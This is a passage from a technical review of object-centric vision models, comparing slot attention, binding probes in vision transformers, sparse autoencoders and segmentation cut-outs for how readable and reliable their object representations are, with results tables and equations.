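To show that people can understand a classifier built on the symbols, Stammer and colleagues trained one to sort images into three classes, each defined by one object. They estimated how much each symbol contributed to the classifier's decisions, kept the most influential ones, looked at example objects for each, and wrote down what it seemed to mean.

| True rule | Meaning of the influential symbols | Resulting explanation |
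| --- | --- | --- |
| Large, gray cube | gray; red or gray; large; gray; gray | "A large gray object" |
| Small, metal cube | cube; small; small; small; small | "A small cube" |
| Large, blue sphere | sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

Each explanation leaves out one property of the true rule, but the explanations could still be accurate. Only one of the three classes contains a large gray object, so a classifier can get every image right without checking for a cube, and "a large gray object" may describe exactly what it does. The classifier could also be using shape, but too weakly to pass the cut-off for influence. We can't tell from the table which is true. Showing the classifier a large gray sphere would help, but Stammer and colleagues do not report having tried that.

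The middle column fits less well with the idea that a block holds one property. Gray appears in four blocks and small in five, and some blocks mix properties. The symbols from block H mean "red or gray" in the first row, "small" in the second and "blue" in the third, so this block represents colour for some objects and size for others. To remove gray from the model, a person has to find all four copies, and deleting the one in block H also removes some information about red.

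The number of blocks probably explains much of this. CLEVR objects have five properties, counting position, but the model has 16 blocks for them, and training doesn't penalise storing the same property in several blocks. Using fewer blocks is not an easy fix, because Singh and colleagues found that four blocks gave low scores on scenes with three properties, while eight or more worked well.

A person can usually put a word to each symbol, but the full set is much harder to read. Someone who wants to know everything the model records about colour has to go through all 16 blocks, most of which contain up to 50 symbols, and notice that several of them overlap. This is far easier than interpreting 2,048 bare numbers, but much harder than reading a table with one column per property.

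### Tying slots to names

The methods so far learn without labels and leave the naming to people. Another group of methods uses labels from the start. In *Neural Slot Interpreters*, Dedhia and Jha (2024) give each training image a list of its objects with properties such as category, size and position. One network turns each entry in the list into a vector, and another maps the slots into the same space. The match between image $x$ and list $y$ is

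$$S_{xy} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{k}\; (s_k \cdot z_n)$$

where $s_k$ is slot $k$ of the image and $z_n$ is entry $n$ of the list. Each entry goes to the slot that fits it best. Training raises the score of each image with its own list and lowers its score with the lists of other images. The list never says which slot an entry belongs to, so the model has to work that out.

This rule lets one slot take several entries, unlike the one-to-one matching that Locatello and colleagues used. That suits photographs, where a single slot often covers several things. In one COCO image, several bowls and a spoon went to the same slot. The masks also improved on COCO, where FG-ARI rose from 40.1 without labels to 44.2, but fell to 32.2 with one-to-one matching. The overlap with semantic classes rose from 26.5 to 32.1, but the overlap with individual objects rose only from 27.2 to 28.1. Dedhia and Jha conclude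 that their method favours classes over individuals. Their method used 15 slots on COCO, while the models without labels or with one-to-one matching used 30 at test time, so the number of slots may explain some of the difference.

An inspector can now look up the descriptions closest to a slot. But she still doesn't know where in the vector each property is encoded, and she can look up only properties that the labels covered. For COCO, the labels gave the category and a bounding box, so the method can identify a bus but not its colour. Dedhia and Jha give the cost of labelling as their main limitation, though a tenth of the COCO labels worked nearly as well as all of them. They also show cases in which a classifier built on the slots gave the right answer while attending to the wrong slots.

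Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, combine labels with a divided slot. Their slots have separate named parts for shape, colour, size, material, position and whether an object is present at all. The model learns mainly by rebuilding images, and a small share of labelled images ties each part to its name. How many labels it needs depends on the property, as these accuracies on CLEVR show:

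| Share of images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (700 images) | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 15% | 84.1 | 78.7 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |

The system turns its predictions into logical statements, such as one saying that object 3 is red, and gives them to a program that searches for rules. With 1% of the labels, the program could find the rule "contains a yellow sphere". A rule about two objects with given sizes and colours needed about 25% of them, and a rule about one object in front of another needed 75%. A person can read both the statements and the rule, which makes this the most readable of the designs. The evidence that each named part holds only its own property is weaker, consisting largely of plots in which objects with the same property cluster together. A reverse probe like the one Majellaro and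 colleagues used would be a harder test. Named properties also don't require slots, since a model can predict them from the output of an ordinary object detector.

### What readable contents depend on

Most of this evidence comes from rendered scenes with a few shapes and colours, where everyone agrees on what the properties are. It is much less clear what the blocks for a street scene should be. Tiwari and colleagues trained their system on one collection of skin lesion photographs and tested whether it could tell malignant from benign lesions in another. With 1% of the labels, it was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer. With 15% or more of the labels, the DINOv2 classifier did better on the second collection.

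Even with 75% of the labels, the two-slot version almost completely failed to learn a rule that combined the diagnosis with the part of the body, while a model that put the whole image into one vector learned it well. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a model that divides the image into regions has trouble capturing the location on the body because it is a property of the whole image. If no slot contains the location, named parts inside a slot can't help.

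Errors in the slots also carry through to everything built on them. Spies and colleagues tested a network that judged patterns among several shapes. On the task that required all six objects in the image, it reached 85% accuracy with perfect object descriptions, 74% with an ordinary convolutional encoder, and 59% with slot attention, which often missed an object. Stammer and colleagues say that their symbols get worse when the underlying blocks are poor. In their Sudoku test on CLEVR, excluding models whose blocks looked bad on inspection raised the success rate after revision from 49.0% to 72.7%. Each Sudoku picture contained only one object, so the puzzles hardly tested another source of unwanted content, the failure of slots to keep neighbouring objects apart.

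Finally, a person has to interpret the symbols. Stammer and colleagues call human inspection essential for trusting them, because groups learned without labels may not match the ones people use. Yet their study had no human participants. The researchers interpreted the symbols themselves, on scenes whose properties they already knew, and these experiments did not measure how long an outsider would take to do the same or how often they would get it wrong.

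## The case that no slot bottleneck is needed

The researchers discussed so far want a model to pass its information about a scene through slots, though they sometimes disagree about what a slot should contain. Other researchers think slots are unnecessary. Some argue that ordinary vision networks learn to bind on their own, so people can read out the objects without changing the network. Some instead use a segmentation program to separate the objects in the image, then encode each one individually.

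### Reading object membership from patch vectors

If a vision transformer binds, its patch vectors should show which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled object masks. They took patch vectors from frozen networks and trained a probe to tell whether two patches lay on the same object. For patches with vectors $x$ and $y$, the probe computes

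$$p(x, y) = \sigma\left(x^{T} W_1^{T} W_2\, y + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce each vector to $k$ numbers, far fewer than it started with. $W_2$ equals $W_1$ except that some of its rows have the opposite sign, so swapping the two patches doesn't change the result. If $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the rows of $W_1$, the expression inside the brackets is

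$$\pm (w_1 \cdot x)(w_1 \cdot y) \pm \dots \pm (w_k \cdot x)(w_k \cdot y) + b$$

The probe therefore measures both patches along $k$ directions, multiplies the two measurements for each direction, and adds or subtracts the products.

The probe needs products of the two patches' features because it has to detect whether the patches match. Suppose every patch on a cat has the vector (1, 0) and every patch on a dog has (0, 1). A linear probe scores each patch and adds the two scores. If a cat patch scores $u$ and a dog patch scores $v$, two cat patches score $2u$, two dog patches score $2v$, and a mixed pair scores $u + v$, which is halfway between, so no cut-off can separate both matching pairs from the mixed one. The dot product $x \cdot y$ of the two patch vectors does separate them, since it is 1 for both matching pairs and 0 for the mixed one. In the experiments, the quadratic probe also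 beat the linear one from the middle layers onward.

The table shows the best accuracy for four large networks. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Training task | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-Large | give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2 |
| Supervised | name the main object in a photograph | 84.2 |
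| CLIP | match images with their captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3 |

The networks are all vision transformers, so Li and colleagues conclude that binding comes from particular training tasks and not from the architecture alone. They suggest that better training could strengthen binding enough to make modules such as slot attention unnecessary.

They also tested whether DINOv2 uses this information. At layer 18, they used the trained probe to extract the part of each patch vector that carries the information, then shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. In a second test, they replaced each part with the average for the patch's object, as marked by the true masks. They then retrained small networks to segment images from the altered vectors. The first two rows give the overlap with the true regions in percent.

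| Measure | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Replaced by object average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation by class | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 | 43.59 |
| Segmentation by individual object | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 | 37.02 |
| Error on DINO's training task | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | not reported |

Shuffling the extracted part hurt the segmentation of individual objects most, as expected if that part identifies objects. But shuffling any part of a patch vector could do some damage, so it would be useful to compare this result with a shuffle along equally many random directions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that binding causes better performance. They also assume that the probe cleanly separates binding from the rest of the vector.

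### What the probe detects

An accuracy of 90.2% does not show that DINOv2 can tell similar objects apart. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly identified which individual car a patch belonged to. In later layers, it grouped all the red cars as one object.

Distance is another problem, because two patches on the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes and measured how their output changed with the distance $d$ between two patches of one object:

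$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On COCO photographs, with vectors from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. At that average, the probe would classify many distant patches of one object as belonging to different objects. The fitted values were about 5.5 patches for $\lambda$, which sets how quickly the probability falls, and 0.43 for the floor $c$. On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more.

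As Singal notes, some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to have similar vectors. He considers the floor more informative because it seems to reflect the object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating objects of the same class than objects of different classes, even after he controlled for distance or object size. So the signal that links the two ends of a long bus may also link it to another bus behind it. He did not identify the cause of the decline, and he measured distance in a straight line, which can be misleading for curved objects.

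However, the probe relies partly on visual continuity, not just on resemblance and closeness. *I Walk the Line* (2026) describes probes trained on images of objects with identical shapes, colours and textures. Rotating each patch in place kept its content and position but broke the lines that continue from one patch to the next. The probes regularly did worse on these scrambled images than on intact ones.

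In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for binding inside the attention mechanism instead, without training a probe. A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Their test compares pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on two different objects of the same category. If two patches on one zebra are three rows and one column apart, the test also includes a pair with the same offset from two different zebras. Neither category nor distance can then distinguish same-object pairs from different-object pairs.

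They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a random pair of patches from the same object gets a higher score than a random pair from different objects. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On held-out Pascal photographs, the similarity of patch vectors scored between 0.55 and 0.63 across eight networks, while the best measure based on queries, keys or attention weights scored between 0.64 and 0.81. It is therefore easier to tell which patches belong to the same individual object from the attention between them than from their vectors.

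These results also cast doubt on the claim that MAE barely binds. Singal's probe performed close to chance on MAE, with an AUC of 0.54, in line with the earlier 76.3% accuracy. But attention in MAE scored 0.812 on the stricter test, the highest of the eight networks. The two sets of experiments used MAE networks of different sizes and different image datasets, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a probe's failure on patch vectors doesn't show that the network as a whole lacks the information.

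To see how a head separates two zebras, Sabri and colleagues averaged the positions that each patch attends to. If patch $i$ gives weight $A_{ij}$ to the patch at position $p_j$, its "attention address" is

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

Patches on one animal tended to have addresses in the same area, even when one lay on the head and another on a leg. When the researchers pasted two identical copies of a zebra into a photograph, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address but hardly affected the other's.

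They then altered the query of a patch on one person to direct its attention to another person. The head's attention shifted to the second person, whereas an equally large random change left it mostly in place. This is strong evidence about how one head works, but later heads still attended more to the first person, so editing this head would not have changed which person the rest of the network associates with the patch.

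### From pairs of patches to a list of objects

Inspecting a scene requires a list of its objects, which a probe for pairs of patches doesn't provide. Each image in the 2025 probing study has 1,369 patches, which make about 936,000 pairs. If the probe were wrong on 9.8% of them, it would make about 92,000 errors per image.

The probe's answers can also contradict one another. On a long train, the probe may link each patch to its neighbours but not the front to the back. A program that joins any chain of linked patches would recover the whole train, but one false link could merge it with the platform. A program that requires every pair in a group to match would avoid that mistake but split the train into pieces. The probe's results don't determine which rule to use, whereas slot attention groups patches within the model itself.

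Sabri and colleagues show that grouping can work without slots. They clustered patches by the part of the query that controls where a patch attends. On 1,587 COCO photographs, this reached an FG-ARI of 0.615, better than both SPOT, a slot model (0.356), and clustering the final DINOv2 vectors (0.289).

But the photographs in this test contain several objects of the same category, and SPOT uses a transformer decoder, which tends to put similar animals into one slot. FG-ARI also ignores the background, which Sabri and colleagues say their method breaks into fragments. Object boundaries were also imperfect.

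Both approaches need some labels, while slot attention can train without any. The probe learns from pairs labelled with true masks. Sabri and colleagues needed fewer labels, using 102 images to choose the heads and set how coarsely to cluster. Labelling a few hundred or even a few thousand images may be worthwhile if a person can then inspect an existing network without retraining it. The need for labels is a larger obstacle when nobody knows in advance what the objects are.

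### Objects that share a code

A network may encode objects in a way that lets a simple classifier tell them apart, even without a separate vector for each object. In *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) trained networks on five sets of synthetic videos showing a few moving objects. One network encoded each frame in a single vector and learned to predict the next frame's vector. Another did the same with a separate slot for each object. The network without slots matched or beat the slotted one at predicting what would happen next.

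To test for object codes, Saanum and colleagues used pairs of frames in which only one object had changed. They subtracted one frame's vector from the other's, took the absolute values, and trained a linear classifier to identify the changed object from them. With the most training data, accuracy was close to 100% on the two simplest sets of videos and around 70% on the harder ones. A similar network that learned from single frames, without predicting the next one, did little better than guessing. Prediction may help because the parts of an object tend to move together.

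The codes still overlapped. Suppose moving a cube changes the first two numbers in the vector by 1 and 9, while moving a sphere changes them by 9 and 1. A linear classifier can easily tell the two changes apart, but both objects affect both numbers. An inspector could identify which object had moved but couldn't delete the sphere by setting one of the numbers to zero.

Saanum and colleagues see an advantage in this overlap. In the network without slots, rotating a heart changed the vector in much the same way as rotating a square, so what the network learned about one object could help with the other. In the slotted model, the same action on different objects produced less similar changes. That comparison seems to treat all of a model's slots as one long vector, so changes to different objects appear in different parts of it. But slot attention gives all its slots the same format, so a person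 could compare the change in one slot with the change in another.

The test also measures less than an inspector would need. Several of the video sets show the same few objects every time, so the classifier only has to recognise familiar objects. It doesn't list the objects in an unfamiliar scene or give their properties. The study doesn't establish whether such codes appear in networks trained on real videos.

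### Sparse autoencoders

The main rival tool for reading the contents of an ordinary network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply it to the patch vectors of CLIP and DINOv2. For a patch vector $x$, the SAE computes

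$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ measures how strongly one dictionary entry is present, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalising the size of the numbers in $f$, which pushes most of them to zero. One of the dictionaries has 24,576 entries. A person works out what an entry stands for by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

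Researchers can switch off an entry, as they can a slot, to see what changes. Stevens and colleagues suppress one entry, rebuild the vector, add back the part of the original that the SAE didn't reproduce, and pass the result to the rest of the model. Suppressing an entry for sand or grass changed how the model segmented that material but not the rest of the scene. Unlike slots, this method works on an existing network without retraining.

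Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found dictionary entries that match broad categories such as whales or woodwind instruments. They measured how many of a category's classes activated the same entry. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 entries covered more than 99% of their category, while six random directions and none of the network's original numbers did. But the dictionaries had 491,520 entries in total, so fewer than one in a thousand met this standard.

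An entry is easy to misread from a few pictures. Stevens and colleagues found a DINOv2 entry that responded to images of Brazil, but in a larger collection, the images that activated it most showed lamps. Two studies from 2026 tested interpretability more systematically, and both had disappointing results.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared dictionary entries with properties that people had labelled in bird photographs and with the object labels in COCO. They allowed several entries to represent one property, since an SAE may split "striped belly" into one entry for stripes and another for bellies. They also edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching entries switched on or off. Their main findings were:

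- The entries matched the labels much less well than linear probes trained on the same vectors.
- Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits.
- Some common measures of interpretability barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model describe what an entry responds to, based on captions of image patches, and then use that description to predict the entry's activity on other patches. If the prediction correlates well with the real activity, the entry is probably easy to describe. Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, the SAEs accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the original vectors, but the average correlation was only 0.02 to 0.43. Other interpretability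 measures mostly did not agree with this score or with one another. In a small survey, the language model's scores roughly matched those of human participants, but Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may partly reflect poor captions.

SAEs also don't solve the binding problem. An SAE applied to a single vector for a whole image might return "red, green, apple, pear" without showing which fruit is red. An SAE applied to patches preserves where each property appears, but it returns a separate list for every patch, and someone still has to group these lists into objects. SAEs are therefore a closer alternative to methods for making slot contents readable than to slots themselves, and researchers could train an SAE on slot vectors.

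### Cutting objects out first

Another way to avoid slots is to separate objects before encoding them. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that segmentation models now do this far better than slot models. They tested two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on the crowded rendered scenes of MOVi-E, which neither model was trained on. The strongest slot model they compared was FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also fine-tunes the pretrained encoder.

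| Model | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The slot models in this comparison were trained on COCO photographs. The original DINOSAUR reached an mBO of 35.5 after training on MOVi-E itself, so the change of images may explain part of the gap, but most of it remains.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used masks to help CLIP classify photographs with misleading backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, needs no further training:

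1. A segmentation or slot model produces masks for the image.
2. For each mask, the method paints everything else grey, crops the image to the object and enlarges it.
3. CLIP encodes each cut-out separately.
4. The method picks one cut-out as the main object and classifies the image from it.

The last step picks the cut-out in one of two ways. One favours cut-outs for which several classifiers give confident predictions. The other uses the correct label to pick the cut-out that CLIP is most likely to classify correctly. The table shows accuracy in percent. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this is accuracy on the group of images where the method did worst.

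| Test | Whole image | Slot masks, picked by confidence | Slot masks, picked with the answer | HQES masks, picked by confidence | HQES masks, picked with the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 92.1 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

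The best results all use the correct answer, which a model doesn't have in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues say they include this version to measure how good the cut-outs are, not as a method to use. Without the answer, HQES masks still improved results on three of the four tests but worsened them on ImageNet-9. The experiment also provides little evidence about what slot vectors contain, because the slot model supplied only masks and CLIP encoded the cut-outs.

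A cut-out is easier to inspect than a slot because the inspector can see exactly what the encoder received. If the mask is accurate, the resulting vector can't contain the colour of a neighbouring object. Slots don't guarantee this, because the encoder mixes information between patches. On Waterbirds, removing the background also worked better than marking the object and leaving the background visible. Grey cut-outs scored 96.0%, while a version of CLIP that receives the mask along with the full image scored 89.1% with HQES masks. Both results used the correct answer to pick the mask.

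Cut-outs can also show whether the background explains a model's errors. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate at recognising animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on dirt, than in typical ones. With the backgrounds painted out, the gap was still 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in the unusual set may simply be harder.

In exchange, the method discards some information. Enlarging every cut-out removes the object's size, and cutting away its surroundings removes its position and whatever it is touching. A model that has to answer "what is on the table?" would have to get that information elsewhere. Each cut-out's vector is also as hard to interpret as any other CLIP vector.

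Defenders of slots can also object that the comparison is unfair, because HQES learned from about 151,000 images with masks and SAM from 11 million, whereas slot models have to discover objects without masks. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers should use all the data they have, and that even infants learn from motion and depth as well as still images.

Their reply is convincing for everyday photographs, because a person who wants to understand a model's answer gains little from knowing that its masks came from unlabelled data. It is less convincing for data where nobody has outlined the objects, such as the spectrum of an unknown chemical mixture. A segmentation model also reflects what the people who prepared its masks counted as one object, which may not suit the task.

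### Describing each cut-out in words

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) goes further and turns each cut-out into a list of named concepts. This resembles the Neural Concept Binder, but the system, OCB, works on photographs and has no slots. A pretrained detector first proposes boxes around objects, and OCB discards those that are too small, too large, too uncertain or too similar to another box. SpLiCE, a method based on CLIP, then describes the whole image and each remaining box with a few words from a large vocabulary. A single linear layer makes the final decision, so a person can see how much each concept contributed.

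On COCOLogic, a set of COCO photographs sorted by rules with names such as "Pair of Pets" and "Animal Meets Traffic", adding concepts from individual objects to those from the whole image raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8%. Allowing more whole-image concepts instead raised it only to 60.0%, so most of the gain came from the object concepts. The best version used Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO itself. With SAM, a more general model, accuracy was 62.4%. On photographs of scenes such as deserts and mountains, adding object concepts hardly helped.

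The descriptions are easy to read but not always right. Small boxes often produce poor concepts, and a box around an apple may include part of the pear beside it. The experiments compare OCB with whole-image concepts, not slots, so they don't show which kind of object representation works better.

OCB also brings back the binding problem at its last step, when it combines the concepts from all the boxes. The simplest method is to add them up, which causes the same ambiguity as adding up the codes for the apple and the pear. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* acknowledges that a person may then be unable to tell which object a concept came from. Joining the lists end to end avoids this, but was generally less accurate than adding them or taking the maximum, probably because the linear layer then has far more inputs to learn from. The easiest version to trace therefore keeps a separate description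 for each object, as a slot model does, and relies on a pretrained detector to find the objects.

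## Do slots match objects reliably?

Separate slot vectors make a scene easier to inspect only if each one represents one whole object. Slots often come close to this on simple rendered scenes, but on photographs and videos they often split an object, merge several objects, or change what they represent from one run or frame to the next.

### Too many slots or too few

A developer usually fixes the number of slots in advance, but the number of objects varies from image to image. Each slot's update is a weighted mean of whatever it attends to, so a spare slot can't stay empty and often takes part of an object that another slot already holds. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) reports that SlotContrast, a slot model for video, had an FG-ARI of 69.3 on MOVi-C with 11 slots but 61.8 with 15. A model trained with a curriculum designed to suppress spare slots scored 74.8 with 15 slots.

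*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl et al., 2026) trained DINOSAUR on COCO photographs with 7 and with 35 slots. With 35 slots, FG-ARI fell from 39.9 to 20.3 and mBO from 28.0 to 22.9. On PACO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and parts, the mBO for objects instead rose from 18.2 to 23.1, perhaps because many of the labelled objects are small. The best number of slots therefore depends on which objects matter, and the model has no information about that.

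When a model has too few slots, some of them have to cover several objects, however well the clustering works. This happens in a typical COCO photograph. These photographs contain about 7.7 objects on average, according to Chatzisavvas and colleagues, but researchers commonly use seven slots for them, and at least one usually goes to the background. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) found that a model trained with too few slots also learns the wrong definition of an object, so its masks are wrong even on images with few enough objects for its slots.

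The number of slots used in training also affects how well a model handles scenes with many more objects than the training scenes had. Krimmel and colleagues ran their 24-slot comparison of the weighted mean and the scaled sum with three training set-ups.

| Training scenes and slots | FG-ARI, mean | FG-ARI, scaled sum | ARI, mean | ARI, scaled sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6 objects, 7 slots | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
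| Up to 6 objects, 11 slots | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Up to 10 objects, 11 slots | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The scaled sum improved FG-ARI in every row, but avoiding spare slots during training helped more. Krimmel and colleagues suggest that spare slots weaken the bottleneck that encourages each slot to hold one object. ARI scores, which include the background, were low, so neither method divided the whole image well.

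### Removing or joining spare slots

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSlot*, remove duplicate slots with a codebook, a learned list of 512 typical slot vectors called prototypes. The method works as follows:

1. Slot attention fills the slots as usual.
2. The model finds the prototype nearest to each slot.
3. If several slots have the same nearest prototype, the model keeps one and discards the rest.
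4. The prototypes of the remaining slots become the starting points for a second run of slot attention. The model adds noise to the image features in this run and reduces it to zero by the last round.
5. During training, each prototype moves towards the final slots that match it.

On COCO, the method raised mBO from 27.7 to 29.5 and ARI from 17.2 to 22.4. Without the step that removes duplicates, mBO was 28.5, so that step accounts for a little over half of the mBO gain. But on the textured scenes of ClevrTex, the method lowered FG-ARI from 82.7 to 77.6 when the model used a diffusion decoder.

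A prototype can also indicate what a slot holds. In examples that Liu and colleagues show, every slot that started from one prototype held a keyboard, and every slot from another held an umbrella. But this suggests a weakness in the removal rule, which compares slots' contents and ignores their positions. If a photograph shows two umbrellas, the slots holding them may both match the umbrella prototype. The model would then discard one slot as a duplicate and reassign its patches to the remaining slots. The average scores don't show how often this happens.

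Slot merging, the method of Chatzisavvas and colleagues, uses location instead, joining slots whose attention masks overlap enough. Let $p_n$ and $q_n$ be two slots' shares of patch $n$, let $P$ and $Q$ be each slot's total share over all patches, and let $I$ be the sum of the products $p_n q_n$. The overlap is then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{I}{P + Q - I}$$

Suppose two slots each have a share of 0.5 in all ten patches of a dog. Their overlap is 2.5 / 7.5, or one third, which is the highest possible value because the shares of a patch can't add up to more than one. If one slot instead has all of the head and the other has all of the body, every product $p_n q_n$ is zero, so the overlap is zero and the slots stay separate. Merging can therefore reunite an object when two slots share its patches, but not when each slot has a separate part.

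Adding merging to a trained DINOSAUR raised its mBO on Pascal photographs from 44.0 to 46.0, and using it during training raised the score to 47.8. Switching off the spare slots without merging them brought no improvement, which suggests that the spare slots held useful information about the object. The method made about 0.7 merges per image on COCO, compared with 8 on the rendered scenes of MOVi-E, where the model starts with 25 slots.

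Merging can also join the wrong slots. Chatzisavvas and colleagues say this happens when neighbouring or partly hidden objects have similar DINO features. FG-ARI would be a poor check on this, since it can give high scores to masks that cover too much. The team left it out of their main comparison for that reason, although merging nearly doubled FG-ARI on MOVi-E, from 32.2 to 64.1.

Another approach is to penalise the model for each slot it uses. *RICOLA* (2026) warns that this penalty can conflict with reconstructing the input and lead to degenerate groupings.

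### Running the model twice

Because slots usually start from random values, two runs on the same image can give different results. Sometimes only the slot numbers change, which doesn't matter if you use the masks to inspect the slots. It's more serious if the second run divides the scene differently.

*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) calls inconsistency between runs a known limitation of random starting slots and uses learned ones instead. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* describes a compromise in which the model learns an average starting point for each slot and adds noise to it during training. After training, the model uses the average alone, so the same image always gives the same slots.

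However, fixed starts have drawbacks. *Learning Object-Centric Video Models by Contrasting Sets* (2020) reports that a model with learned starts could no longer handle scenes with more objects than in training. In the 2023 study of slot numbers, random starts also did better on CLEVR when there were too many slots. The evidence from COCO is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that BO-QSA, Jia and colleagues' method with learned starts, had a slightly higher mBO than ordinary slot attention (28.3 against 27.7) but a lower FG-ARI (35.0 against 38.6).

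A model can divide an image the same way every time and still be wrong. If there are two plausible ways to divide the image, several random starts may reveal both, but a fixed start shows only one.

Published error margins don't measure this kind of repeatability. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences*, for example, gives an mBO of 33.4 ± 0.2 on COCO over three random seeds. This shows that the average over thousands of photographs is stable, but the masks on a single photograph could still change a lot. An inspector can check this for a model that uses random starts by running it several times on the same image and comparing the masks.

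### Parts and wholes

Some disagreements between slots and labels aren't mistakes. A label might treat a chair as one object while the slots divide it into a back, a seat and four legs. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that reconstruction error doesn't determine which of these divisions the model should find.

They tried to make the model represent both objects and parts. Their top-down version finds objects first, then runs slot attention again inside each object's mask to find parts. Their bottom-up version finds parts first, then groups the part slots into objects. On PACO, they counted a part as found if a mask overlapped it by at least half. The top-down version found 2.2% of the labelled parts and the bottom-up version found 1.7%. When a model found both a part and the object it belonged to, it linked them correctly at least 96% of the time, but these cases covered less than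 1% of the labelled parts.

A language model that received the top-down version's part slots answered 48.6% of questions about images correctly, compared with 47.5% for seven ordinary slots and 48.1% for 35. With the original patch features and no slots, it answered 49.3%. A model can therefore answer questions well from slots that rarely match the parts people would name, so good answers are weak evidence that its slots match particular objects or parts.

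*A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) builds a hierarchy by dividing the same scene with 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 slots, then assigning each finer slot to the coarser slot whose mask contains the largest share of it. An inspector could use this to see whether a "chair" slot splits into sensible parts. But the rule assigns a parent even when no coarser slot contains the finer one well, so she should check how well the masks fit before trusting the hierarchy.

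### Using several layers of the encoder

Slot models also tend to put several things of the same kind into one slot, such as all the people in a photograph. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the encoder's layers to try to improve the masks. DINOSAUR and SPOT take their features only from the last layer of DINO, but different layers can lead to different groupings. In one photograph, features from layer 10 put a person and a dog in one slot, while features from later layers separated the two but included some background.

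MUFASA runs a separate slot attention module on each of the last four layers. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs slots from neighbouring layers so that their masks overlap as much as possible, and a small network combines each group of four matched slots into one. On Pascal, MUFASA's network raised SPOT's mBO from 48.1 to 51.3, while simply averaging the matched slots left it at 48.1.

The method still doesn't reliably separate similar objects. On COCO, it raised DINOSAUR's mBO by 3.3 points when measured against masks of object classes, but by only 1.1 points against masks of individual objects. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that their model still tends to group several people into one slot.

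### The best scores on photographs

The table shows how much slot merging and MUFASA improved existing models, with mBO measured against individual objects. GLASS is a slot model with a diffusion decoder.

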